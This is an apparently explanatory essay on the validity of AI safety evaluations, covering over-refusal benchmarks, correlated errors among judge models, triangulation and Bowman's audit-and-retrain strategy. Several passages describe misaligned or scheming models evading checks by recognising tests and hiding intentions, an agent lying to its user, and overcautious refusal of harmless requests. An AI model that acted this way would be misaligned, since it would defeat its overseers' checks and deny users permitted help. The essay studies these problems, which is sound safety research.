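The benchmarks' main success is in separating refusal from over-refusal. A refusal benchmark measures how often a model declines harmful requests, and an over-refusal benchmark measures how often it declines harmless ones. Researchers introduced over-refusal benchmarks to catch overcautious models, which score well on refusal benchmarks. Models that did better on refusal did tend to do worse on over-refusal, and treating the two as separate traits improved predictions by 0.062, the largest gain for any pair of concepts.

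This does not prove that there are two traits, because a single trait, readiness to refuse, would raise one score and lower the other. The item-level test can't rule out a single trait, because a higher θ in the formula always means more success on both benchmarks. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour for this reason, but they describe no such step for over-refusal. The second score is still useful, because with it a model that refuses everything no longer looks perfect.

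### A bias test that resembles a reasoning test

Desai and colleagues also asked whether some benchmarks belonged under a different concept. One was BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

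The researchers found that, ignoring signs, BBQ-accuracy's average correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its average correlation with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). The difference was similar, 0.14 in favour of knowledge, for a fairness test that asks models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. This test's correlation with knowledge was negative, perhaps because a model that knows more about real inequality predicts larger gaps between groups. By contrast, OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, correlated much more strongly with its own concept than with any of three capabilities.

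The bias benchmarks agree so little with one another that BBQ-accuracy could pass this test without correlating strongly with reasoning. Reasoning and knowledge are also barely distinguishable in these data, so the correlations show only that BBQ-accuracy is close to general capability. The case that it measures reasoning in particular comes from reading the questions and from an earlier factor analysis that also grouped BBQ with reasoning tests. This matters in practice because, according to Desai and colleagues, BBQ-accuracy was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6. BBQ also has a separate bias score.

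### How much of a score comes from its format

Some bias benchmarks give separate scores for gender and race, which comes close to a crossed design. If the scores measured gender bias and racial bias, two gender scores from different benchmarks should correlate more strongly than a gender score and a race score from the same benchmark. Desai and colleagues found instead that correlations within a benchmark exceeded correlations within a demographic target by 0.72 on average.

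In the additive model of sycophancy and deception, this gap equals *m* − *t*(1 − ρ), where *m* is the method's share of the variance, *t* is the trait's share and ρ is the correlation between the traits. A gap of 0.72 therefore requires *m* to be at least 0.72, even if gender bias and racial bias are the same trait. However, "method" here includes everything that differs between benchmarks, which may include the definition of bias.

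The researchers then used a regression on pairs of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal to estimate how much a shared concept and a shared score format each add to the correlation. When they distinguished three formats (multiple choice, free text with exact matching, and free text graded by a judge model), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a judge model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to about zero (−0.058).

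The second result is weaker than it looks because only the refusal benchmarks in this regression used a judge model, so dividing benchmarks by judge is almost the same as dividing refusal from capability. The one exception is the multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, which tests refusal but doesn't use a judge. It clustered with other multiple-choice tests rather than the other refusal tests, as the researchers' explanation predicts, but it is only one case. The researchers also regraded four benchmarks with a second judge model, and the difference between the two coefficients stayed at 0.58. That makes a quirk of their default judge less likely as the cause, but it doesn't separate the effect of using a judge from the effect of testing refusal.

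Personality questionnaires allow a cleaner test, because they ask about one trait in opposite directions. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item questionnaire that 20,993 people had also answered. "I worry about things" counts towards neuroticism and "I keep my cool" counts against it. They wrote each response as

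*x* = *m* + *k*(θ − *m*) + *b* + ε,

where *m* is the middle of the scale, θ the trait, *b* a tendency towards one end of the scale whatever the question, and ε noise. The direction *k* is +1 for the first kind of item and −1 for the second. A strong trait therefore moves the averages of the two kinds apart, while a response bias moves them together. Across respondents,

covariance of the two averages = variance of *b* − variance of θ.

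Across the questionnaire's five traits, the correlation between the two averages ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 for people and from +0.61 to +0.81 for models. If ρ is this correlation, the bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the systematic variation, which is 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models. For neuroticism, the share is 9% in people and 84% in models.

A reliability check would have missed this. Meyer and colleagues examined 29 questionnaire scales and behavioural tasks. On those with few or no reversed items, the models' answers were highly consistent, with Cronbach's alpha, a common index of reliability, between 0.85 and 0.96. On those with a balance of reversed and unreversed items, consistency fell to about zero. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reversed items correlated with consistency at −0.95 for models, compared with −0.41 for people. The behavioural tasks were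 no better than the questionnaires, because a model that tends to choose option B will appear risk-seeking whenever B is the risky choice.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that repeated tests recover stable profiles specific to each model. This is compatible with the findings above, because Meyer and colleagues found that a model's response bias is also stable. A profile can therefore be reproducible and still describe how the model uses the scale.

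However, the 81% to 90% figure is a ratio, and it is high partly because the models hardly differ on the traits. Items such as "I like to go to parties" may mean little for a language model, and Meyer and colleagues leave open whether better questions would reveal stable traits. Proprietary models also showed about half as much bias as open ones, though the sample included only ten proprietary models.

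### What a weak correlation can mean

Desai and colleagues point out that many safety concepts may have several dimensions, so they do not conclude that safety benchmarks with low correlations are badly made. Their "unsafe behaviour" group, for example, combines tests of hazardous knowledge about weapons, sycophancy and advanced AI risks. There is no obvious reason why a model that flatters its users should know more about chemical weapons. In the "bias" group, one benchmark tests for discrimination between groups of people, while another rewards models for treating them differently when the context calls for it. A model that ignores group membership could do well on the first and badly on the second.

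Some useful measures are composites whose parts need not correlate at all. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to summarise a newborn's condition from five signs. Bean and colleagues found that 61% of the benchmarks in their review defined the target property as a composite, and they recommend measuring the parts separately. If a concept is composite, a weak correlation between two tests of it is no evidence against either test. But it does show that a developer who reports one bias benchmark has not measured "bias" in general.

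Scoring rules can also mix concepts within one benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions on hazardous knowledge. Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, so the score can't distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from one that withholds it.

General ability complicates the picture further. In 2024, Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with a model's general capability score, as Desai and colleagues recount. Such a factor can make unrelated tests agree. Suppose two safety tests correlate at 0.5, and each correlates at 0.7 with general ability. The correlation that remains after removing ability is

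(0.5 − 0.7 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.7²)) ≈ 0.02,

so the apparent convergence was almost entirely general ability. The same factor can also hide agreement. If two tests correlate at only 0.1, but one correlates with ability at 0.5 and the other at −0.5, the same calculation gives about 0.47. This could happen in practice, because privacy and unsafe-behaviour scores have strong negative correlations with capability. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not remove a general factor, and suggest that future work subtract the main component from each benchmark first. If training improves safety and ability together, though, that would remove some real safety differences too.

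In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to explain the general factor by analysing 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems. The tasks' rankings of the models correlated at 0.64 on average, and still at 0.48 after Kearns removed the part that model size predicted. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Kearns argued that this factor was largely a proxy for size and proposed a "structured capabilities model", in which size affects several capabilities, which in turn affect the scores. The largest factor in the proposed model explained only 41%.

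But the dominant factor may have broken up because of how Kearns transformed the scores, not because of size. The transformation allowed for an S-shaped relation between capability and performance, and with it alone the largest factor again explained 41%. The new model's average error on held-out tasks was 1.16, against 1.47 for an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study is good evidence that one factor can dominate a set of capability tests, but weaker evidence about the cause. It included no safety benchmarks.

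Factor analysis and correlation both assume that the subjects are a sample from some population, and Kearns doubts that language models form one. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the set of available models changes quickly. Because related models resemble each other, Desai and colleagues resampled whole model families instead of single models in their rank correlations. But their 31 families come from only 15 developers, and they count Alibaba's Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5 as separate families. For one pair of benchmarks, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.61 with 53 independent models and −0.14 to 0.76 with 15, and the true uncertainty is probably somewhere between the two. Their averages over many pairs are steadier, and the main differences appeared in both the older and the newer models.

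The lack of a crossed design is harder to fix afterward. To separate format from concept, someone would have to put the same refusal and reasoning questions into several formats and run them on the same models. Desai and colleagues accept this limit. They write of "convergence" and "discrimination" among groups of benchmarks, and do not claim to have established the validity of any one test. They have released their models' answers and scores, so the developer of a new benchmark could run it on some of the same models and compare the rankings at fairly low cost.

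Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, propose a more systematic design. Their table has three traits as rows (alignment, pluralism and robustness) and four ways of asking as columns (a direct question, a paraphrase, another language and an assigned persona). They would convert every answer into a point in a mathematical space and use distances between points as scores. A model's instability under paraphrase, for example, would be the average distance of its answers from their centre. They exclude logic, arithmetic and code, where a tiny change in the text can reverse the meaning. They supply formulas and an empty table but ran no experiment, so their claim that the underlying dimensions are independent is still an assumption. Every distance would also depend on the software that turns text into points, so an error in that software could affect every cell of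 the table.

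## Triangulation: when agreement between methods is evidence

Agreement between two methods means little if a single fault could have produced both results. Triangulation means answering one question with methods whose main sources of error are unrelated, so that a shared mistake is unlikely to explain their agreement. The name comes from surveying, where a surveyor calculates a hard-to-measure distance from easier ones.

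Unlike triangulation, replication applies the same method again, so it repeats any systematic error. Averaging, as in a meta-analysis, assumes that every study gives an unbiased estimate of the same quantity. If a sound instrument puts a model's deception rate at 5% and a faulty one puts it at 25%, the average of 15% is wrong, but the 20-point gap is a sign that at least one instrument is wrong. Triangulation can also work on a single model, which the multitrait-multimethod matrix cannot. If both methods report in the same unit, triangulation can expose errors that shift every score by the same amount, which the matrix misses.

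### From worn floor tiles to predicted biases

Campbell, who had devised the matrix with Fiske, later co-wrote *Unobtrusive Measures* (Webb, Campbell and colleagues, 1966), a book about measurements that don't need the cooperation of the people measured. Webb and colleagues objected to social scientists' dependence on interviews and questionnaires, mainly because every method has biases and researchers were using these two alone. One of their alternatives was to judge an exhibit's popularity by the wear on the floor around it. At a Chicago museum, staff had to replace the tiles around an exhibit of hatching chicks every six weeks, while tiles elsewhere lasted for years. Tile wear may mislead if an exhibit stands near the entrance, but it isn't affected by visitors' wish to please an interviewer.

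Webb and colleagues wanted measures that share the component of interest but differ in their irrelevant components. They thought some measures should count more than others. In an example they borrowed, dog tracks in the mud outweigh the sworn testimony of a hundred witnesses that no dog passed by.

In 1970, the sociologist Norman Denzin distinguished triangulation of data, investigators, theories and methods (Harvey, 2012, *Researching the Real World*). In an AI evaluation, collecting transcripts on another day would count as data triangulation, and adding a second grader would count as investigator triangulation. Neither would reveal a badly designed scenario. Denzin later gave up the aim of checking results. His *Triangulation* (2015) calls the interpretive version an alternative to validation that adds depth and does not try to capture objective reality. That may suit the study of social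 meanings, but if a parser discards correct answers, the score is wrong however many perspectives a researcher brings to it.

In a 1981 essay, the philosopher William Wimsatt called a result robust if several independent ways of measuring, deriving or detecting it all lead to it. He also warned of false robustness. Biologists had built many mathematical models of group selection, which led to the same conclusion, that it was seldom important. The models agreed partly because they shared simplifying assumptions that favoured this conclusion. One was that migrants from all groups mix in a single pool, which wipes out differences between groups.

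*Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) sets minimum criteria for using triangulation in research into the causes of disease. Researchers should compare at least two approaches whose key biases are unrelated, make sure that the approaches address the same causal question, and allow for differences in when and for how long people were exposed. They should also state each approach's main biases and, where possible, predict their direction. Ideally, some of the biases should point in opposite directions.

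A little algebra shows why opposite directions help. Let one instrument be able only to overstate a model's deception rate T, and another only to understate it. Ignoring random error, their results are

A = T + *a* and B = T − *b*, with *a* and *b* zero or greater,

so A − B = *a* + *b*. If the two results are equal, both biases must be zero. If they are 7% and 4%, the true rate lies between them and neither instrument is off by more than 3 points. Two instruments that both overstate the rate give no such guarantee, since both could report 7% when the true rate is 2%. The guarantee is only as good as the predicted directions, which are easy to adjust after seeing the results. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* accordingly describes triangulation as predominantly prospective, with researchers choosing complementary approaches in advance.

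Lawlor and colleagues applied their criteria to the claim that breastfeeding makes children slimmer later in life. Observational studies, mostly of people of European origin, had found such a link. In Britain, richer and better-educated mothers breastfeed more, so social advantage would exaggerate any real effect. The link disappeared in a group of low- and middle-income countries where social advantage had little connection with breastfeeding or went with less of it. A trial of breastfeeding promotion among 17,046 women in Belarus found no effect on children's body mass index, although its most likely bias would have favoured breastfeeding. The researchers also looked at an outcome that breastfeeding could hardly influence. Breastfed children were less likely to live in homes invaded by pigeons, and this association was as strong as the one with obesity. Comparisons between siblings were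 too small to be conclusive, but the other evidence suggested no meaningful effect.

### Counting molecules

The standard example of successful triangulation is the French physicist Jean Perrin's case for the existence of atoms. In *Les Atomes* (1913), Perrin listed thirteen determinations of Avogadro's number, which is the number of molecules in a mole, a standard quantity of a substance. Some came from resin grains suspended in water, which become sparser with height and move about as molecules strike them. Others came from the blue of the sky, the radiation of hot bodies and the decay of radium. Radium emits particles that become helium atoms, so physicists can work out how many atoms a given volume of helium contains by counting the particles and measuring the gas.

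The estimates of Avogadro's number ranged from about 6.0 × 10²³ to 7.5 × 10²³. A badly calibrated microscope could distort the estimate from resin grains but not the one from the colour of the sky. If matter were not made of molecules, there would be no reason for such different calculations to give nearly the same number.

The methods were not all independent, since several of those using resin relied on the size of the grains. The agreement was also imprecise, with several of Perrin's figures more than 10% above the modern value of 6.02 × 10²³. It was excellent evidence that molecules exist, but much weaker evidence about the second digit of Avogadro's number.

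### The argument against a common error

The reasoning has four steps:

1. The methods address the same question.
2. Their errors have separate causes.
3. Their results agree.
4. Separate causes would seldom produce the same wrong answer, so a common error is unlikely.

Methods applied to the same subject can still measure different things. Lawlor and colleagues compared three estimates of how much lower blood pressure reduces heart disease. Genetic studies gave the largest effect, long-term observational studies a smaller one, and drug trials the smallest. The expected biases would have produced the reverse, by exaggerating the effect in the observational studies and trials. Duration probably explains the difference. The genetic studies compared people over an average of 55 years, the observational studies over 13, and the trials over about 5. After allowing for this, the results were broadly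 consistent. Lawlor and colleagues also considered duration when estimates differed on how a mother's blood sugar affects her baby's weight, but one estimate still looked too large, and they called for more evidence.

Two methods can also appear to agree when they measure different things. A model may pass both a test for flattery and a test for sabotage, but passing the second is little evidence that it doesn't flatter. Denzin reports a broader objection from the sociologist Silverman, that every social action is unique, so nobody can observe the same one twice. This objection applies less to a saved transcript, which any number of graders can read.

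Requiring separate causes is stricter than requiring different methods. Lawlor and colleagues give the example of cholesterol and heart disease. A trial of statins and a study of inherited gene variants look very different, but if the variants act on the same biological pathway as the drug, any side effect of that pathway could bias both results. Lawlor and colleagues also exclude applying several statistical techniques to one dataset, because all of them would inherit the same measurement errors. By the same standard, having three judge models grade one set of transcripts is a useful check on the judges but does not triangulate the model's behaviour.

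Agreement is stronger evidence when the results could easily have differed. Perrin's methods could have given numbers that differed by factors of ten. Two checks that answer only "clear" or "flagged" would agree half the time even if each answer were decided by a coin toss, and two checks that rarely flag anything would almost always agree. An evaluator can also manufacture agreement by investigating only disagreements and correcting one instrument until it matches the other.

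### What two clear results are worth

Even if the first three steps hold, the last one is a matter of probability. Take a developer who believes that a new model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend. A check misses 20% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 10% of aligned ones. After one clear result, Bayes' theorem gives

P(misaligned | clear) = (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 2.4%.

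If another check has the same error rates and the two checks err independently, two clear results give

P(misaligned | both clear) = (0.1 × 0.2²) / (0.1 × 0.2² + 0.9 × 0.9²) ≈ 0.5%.

Independence here means independence given the truth. Among misaligned models, a miss by one check must make a miss by the other no more likely, and the same must hold for false flags among aligned models. Now let some common cause make both checks miss in 10% of misaligned cases, such as a model's ability to recognise tests. To keep each check's total miss rate at 20%, each must miss one ninth of the remaining misaligned models, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The chance that both miss a misaligned model is then

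0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.111,

compared with 0.04 under independence. Two clear results now leave a 1.5% chance of misalignment, nearly three times as much. The table extends the calculation to more checks, assuming that the common cause defeats all of them and that false flags remain independent.

| Number of checks, all clear | Chance of misalignment if misses are independent | Chance if a common cause defeats every check in 10% of misaligned cases |
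|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 0.001% | 2.0% |

When checks can all fail for the same reason, adding more soon stops helping, and passing six is slightly weaker evidence of alignment than passing two. This is because a model that can defeat every check is certain to pass each new one, while an aligned model has a 10% chance of being falsely flagged each time.

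An evaluator who tested each check separately on models known to be misaligned would measure a miss rate of 20% in both columns. The difference between the columns appears only when the evaluator runs both checks on the same models. With the common cause, a misaligned model that gets past one check has a 56% chance of getting past the other, instead of 20%. How often real instruments fail together therefore has to be measured.

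### When repetition beats variety

The calculation assumes that the developer knows how good the checks are. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) considers a scientist who doesn't know whether an instrument works at all. Its result contradicts the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal.

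In their model, an instrument is perfectly reliable with probability *r*. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability *a* whatever the truth. When the reports concern the same consequence of the hypothesis, two positive reports from separate instruments confirm it more than two from a single instrument only if

2(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) < 1.

Repeating a test with one instrument therefore gives stronger evidence than adding a second instrument when instruments are probably unreliable and an unreliable one seldom gives a positive report. In one example, the hypothesis is that a model is misaligned, its prior probability is again 10%, and a flag counts as a positive report. With *r* at 0.2 and *a* at 0.1, two flags from one instrument raise the probability of misalignment to 74%, compared with 58% for one flag from each of two instruments. An instrument that flags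 at random would flag the model twice in only 1% of cases, so a repeated flag is good evidence that the instrument works.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replied that unreliable sources are better described as systematically biased, meaning that each gives the same report every time, whatever the truth. If 10% of unreliable instruments always flag and the rest never do, the numbers change as follows.

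| How an unreliable instrument behaves | Two flags from one instrument | One flag from each of two instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Reports at random on every run | 74% | 58% |
| Gives the same report on every run | 28% | 58% |

Under Claveau's assumption, the second flag from the same instrument adds nothing to the 28% that a single flag gives. Which assumption is right depends on the fault. A judge model with erratic verdicts resembles the randomiser, while a bug in scoring code usually resembles Claveau's biased source, as in the robotics benchmark that Jiang tested. For silent errors like these bugs, a different instrument is much more informative than another run of the same one.

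Claveau did find that when sources are partly independent, a little more independence can reduce confirmation. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, argues that these exceptions come from an inconsistent way of measuring independence. They disappear under a simpler measure, but the exceptions that Bovens and Hartmann found remain.

In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes allow reliable instruments to make mistakes and biased ones to give reports that partly track the truth. In their model, repeating a test with the same instrument can also provide stronger evidence than using different instruments, but only when a positive report from a biased instrument is better evidence than one from an unbiased instrument. This condition doesn't depend on how likely the instrument is to be biased.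 The exception is narrow, since evaluators mostly worry about bias because it makes reports less informative.

A more troublesome exception concerns variety in what an instrument tests. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, by Claveau and Grenier, assumes systematic bias and gives an example with a source that is reliable with probability 0.75. In an alignment version of the example, the hypothesis is that a model is scheming, with a prior of 50%, and the source looks for behaviours that each occur in 33% of schemers and 1% of other models. One positive report raises the probability of scheming to 79%. A second positive report on the same behaviour leaves it at 79%, but a positive report from the same source on a different behaviour lowers it to 67%. Even a schemer would seldom show both behaviours, so the evaluator begins to suspect that the source flags everything.

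Claveau and Grenier also prove that, with these biased sources, two wholly independent instruments always give stronger confirmation than a single shared instrument if the behaviours tested stay the same. But testing a different behaviour gives weaker confirmation than retesting the same one in 28% of the possible parameter combinations with a shared instrument, and in 18% with independent instruments. These percentages are not probabilities, because nobody knows which combinations are common in practice. Claveau and Grenier keep the thesis as a rule of thumb. For an evaluator who suspects the instrument, their results favour changing it before changing the behaviour under test.

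### Bumpers

In *Putting up Bumpers* (April 2025), Sam Bowman of Anthropic proposed an alignment strategy that depends on this kind of redundancy. It is meant for early AI systems that match human experts in at least some important fields. Developers would train a model and audit it with many "largely-independent" methods, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour and inspection of the model's internal workings. If they found a warning sign, they would look for its cause, rewind part of the training and try again. They would continue monitoring the model after release.

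The cause may be a simple mistake. Bowman describes a problem that persisted through substantial safety training until a colleague noticed that the team had left out data prepared for the purpose, at least partly because of a typo in a configuration file.

Bowman accepts that no single method is robust enough to rely on, but expects half a dozen well-built ones to detect any potentially catastrophic misalignment in such systems. The strategy rests on the hypothesis that the cycle will probably reach a point where warning signs stop, and that a model which reaches it is very likely to be aligned. The second half depends on the argument that the methods don't share a common error. In the earlier table, six clear results left a 0.001% chance of misalignment if the checks missed independently and 2% if they shared a weakness. Six checks with those error rates would also flag 47% of aligned models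 at least once, so developers would spend much of their time investigating false alarms.

Unlike the molecules Perrin studied, a misaligned model might try to evade the checks on it, which would give their errors a common cause. Bowman acknowledges this danger but replies that the model would have to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning and its readable internal states while telling real opportunities to misbehave from staged ones. To test this, Bowman proposes that researchers who know all the checks build a deliberately misaligned model to get past them. This tests the checks jointly, as the calculation requires. If the model gets past the checks, the researchers have found a weakness, but if it doesn't, the evidence for safety is only indirect, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

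Repeating the cycle also weakens the checks, since each round of retraining selects a little for models that can pass them. How much this matters depends partly on how likely misalignment was to begin with. If a developer's failures suggest that 90% of its training runs produce misaligned models, then two clear results from the independent checks above still leave a 31% chance of misalignment, rather than 0.5%. Bowman thinks that an excellent and varied set of checks might survive thousands of rounds, but that with only two or three checks, a handful of rounds could let a dangerous model through. The more rounds a developer needs, the more useful it is to add new checks late in the process.

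## When instruments share their errors

Bowman's strategy needs half a dozen checks that seldom fail together. Checks with different names can still share a part, and they fail together when that part fails. The office agent described earlier may lie to its user about a mistake. If a parser cuts off the end of each transcript, where the agent confesses, three judge models that read the parser's output will all miss the confession. A missing scenario file would likewise make the agent look honest under every scaffold and every judge.

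Other sources of shared error are harder to notice. Judge models from rival companies are trained on much of the same text, so they may all overrate fluent cover stories. Models in the same family have even more in common, including training methods. A research team that never thought of lying by omission will leave it out of the questionnaire, the scenarios and the grading instructions. If the agent recognises every test as a test, it can behave well in all of them, even if different teams wrote them.

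### How many instruments a panel is worth

A short derivation shows how much a common part costs. Let *n* instruments measure the same property, and let the error of each vary from case to case with variance σ². Split the error of instrument *i* into a part that all the instruments share and a part of its own:

error of *i* = S + U*ᵢ*.

If S accounts for a share *r* of the variance, the errors of any two instruments correlate at *r*. Averaging the instruments shrinks the separate parts and leaves S alone, so the variance of the average is

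*r*σ² + (1 − *r*)σ²/*n* = σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

With *k* fully independent instruments, the variance would be σ²/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of instruments:

*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Nine judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as 9/5 = 1.8 independent judges. As the number of judges *n* grows, the equivalent number of independent judges *k* approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it, where *r* is the correlation between the judges' errors.

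| Correlation between errors | 3 instruments | 9 instruments | 100 instruments | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If one judge's score is typically off by 10 points, the average of nine judges with independent errors is typically off by about 3.3. If the judges' errors are correlated at *r* = 0.5, the average of nine is off by about 7.5, and even an unlimited number of judges would only reduce that to about 7.1. Replacing a few of the nine with judges that make different mistakes would reduce the error more than adding ninety of the same kind.

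The *r* in this formula is the correlation between the judges' errors. Two excellent judges give highly correlated scores because both are accurate, so an evaluator must run the judges on control cases to measure *r*. The formula also covers only errors that vary between cases. If all the judges share an error that is the same in every case, it stays in the average however large the panel is.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

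Software engineers had a similar hope decades before judge models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs them all on each input and uses the majority output. If the programs fail independently, two of them will hardly ever fail on the same input. Some engineers also proposed using the method for testing, treating an output as correct whenever two versions agreed on it.

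The best-known test of the assumption is in Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple missile-defence system. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all the programs on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests.

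Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But they failed together more often than independent programs would. If programs with failure rates *p*₁ to *p*₂₇ fail independently, the chance that none fails on an input is the product of all the terms (1 − *pᵢ*). Subtracting that chance and the chance of exactly one failure from 1 gives the chance of two or more. At the observed failure rates, independence predicts fewer than 130 such inputs in a million, but Knight and Leveson counted 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% level.

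Programs written in different states also failed on the same inputs, so a shared classroom does not explain the result. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California also failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. Some of the common faults came from misunderstandings that any programmer might have. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. The specification did not cause either mistake.

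Voting still made failures much rarer. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a vote among three. If the programs had failed independently, the vote's rate would have been about 0.000001. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the vote's failure rate by a factor of nearly 40.

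The reply also reports that many of the faults that made programs fail together looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the code, but were triggered by the same kind of input. This makes shared errors harder to predict. Two evaluation pipelines that share no code could likewise fail together, for example because very long transcripts overload the parser in one and the judge in the other.

Critics led by the computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis argued that a more disciplined way of writing the programs would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that none of the critics' own experiments had tested independence. A group led by NASA tested it with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, using a method close to the one the critics recommended, and also rejected independence. Both experiments used small programs, so neither gives a general value for the correlation. Butler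 and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that where failures must be extremely rare, no feasible amount of testing could justify assuming independence, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to replace testing.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started generating many versions of a program because language models have made each version so cheap. An evaluator could now have a model write three grading scripts in a few minutes, but if one model writes all three, the scripts may have more in common than programs written by 27 students.

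### Language models that make the same mistakes

Two studies from the first half of 2025 measured how often language models err together. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions because two models that are both wrong can choose the same answer or different ones. For every pair of models on a leaderboard, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same answer.

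| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Comparison with the baseline overstates shared error, because even unrelated test-takers would pick the more tempting wrong answers more often. A mistake in the answer key would also count as a shared error by every model that answered correctly. But neither explanation accounts for the differences between pairs. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement on errors was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and another 8 points higher for models with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their remaining errors, even when they had different makers and designs. One pair on HELM, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong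 answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

Shared errors inflate grades when one model judges another. Take a judge that would itself answer 80% of the questions correctly and a model that answers 60% correctly. Let both be right on 55% of the questions and both wrong on 15%. If the judge accepts every answer that matches its own, the model's measured accuracy is

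55% + 15% × (chance of the same wrong answer).

This comes to the correct 60% at the random rate of one third, and to 64% at the 60% rate seen on HELM. Kim and colleagues found this pattern with real judges, which overrated models less accurate than themselves, and overrated models from their own company the most. The judges underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong when it believes the answer is wrong.

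Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, dealt with a complication in measuring similarity. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will be right together or wrong together on 82% of questions by chance alone (0.9² + 0.1²). A fair measure subtracts this chance agreement and divides by the most that could remain:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

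If the two models agree in this sense on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5. For models of equal accuracy, this equals the correlation *r* between their errors, so nine judges like these would count as 1.8 independent ones. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probabilities the models assign to each answer.

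In tests of nine judge models, a judge's scores rose with its similarity to the model it graded, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this is legitimate, because a more accurate model deserves higher scores and is also more similar to a good judge. Controlling for accuracy lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but did not eliminate it. In one example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model was actually right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Keeping a model from grading its own work, as several leaderboards do, therefore does not remove the bias.

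They also compared 130 models in bands of similar ability, leaving out pairs from the same developer, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend gives reason to doubt that better judges will also be more independent, though the study is correlational. Both studies also predate the models that evaluators now use and rely largely on questions with one right answer. The errors of judges that look for deception in a long transcript may correlate more strongly or more weakly.

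### Claude models as judges of Claude

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, shows how these dependencies arise in practice. Earlier or more capable Claude models did much of the work in its alignment assessment.

| Task in the assessment | Model that did it |
|---|---|
| Summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts and flag surprising behaviour | Opus 4.7 |
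| Probe and score the model in about 1,300 scenarios, twice each | Mythos Preview, and a version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards |
| Score about 1,000 conversations for adherence to Anthropic's written principles | Opus 4.7 |
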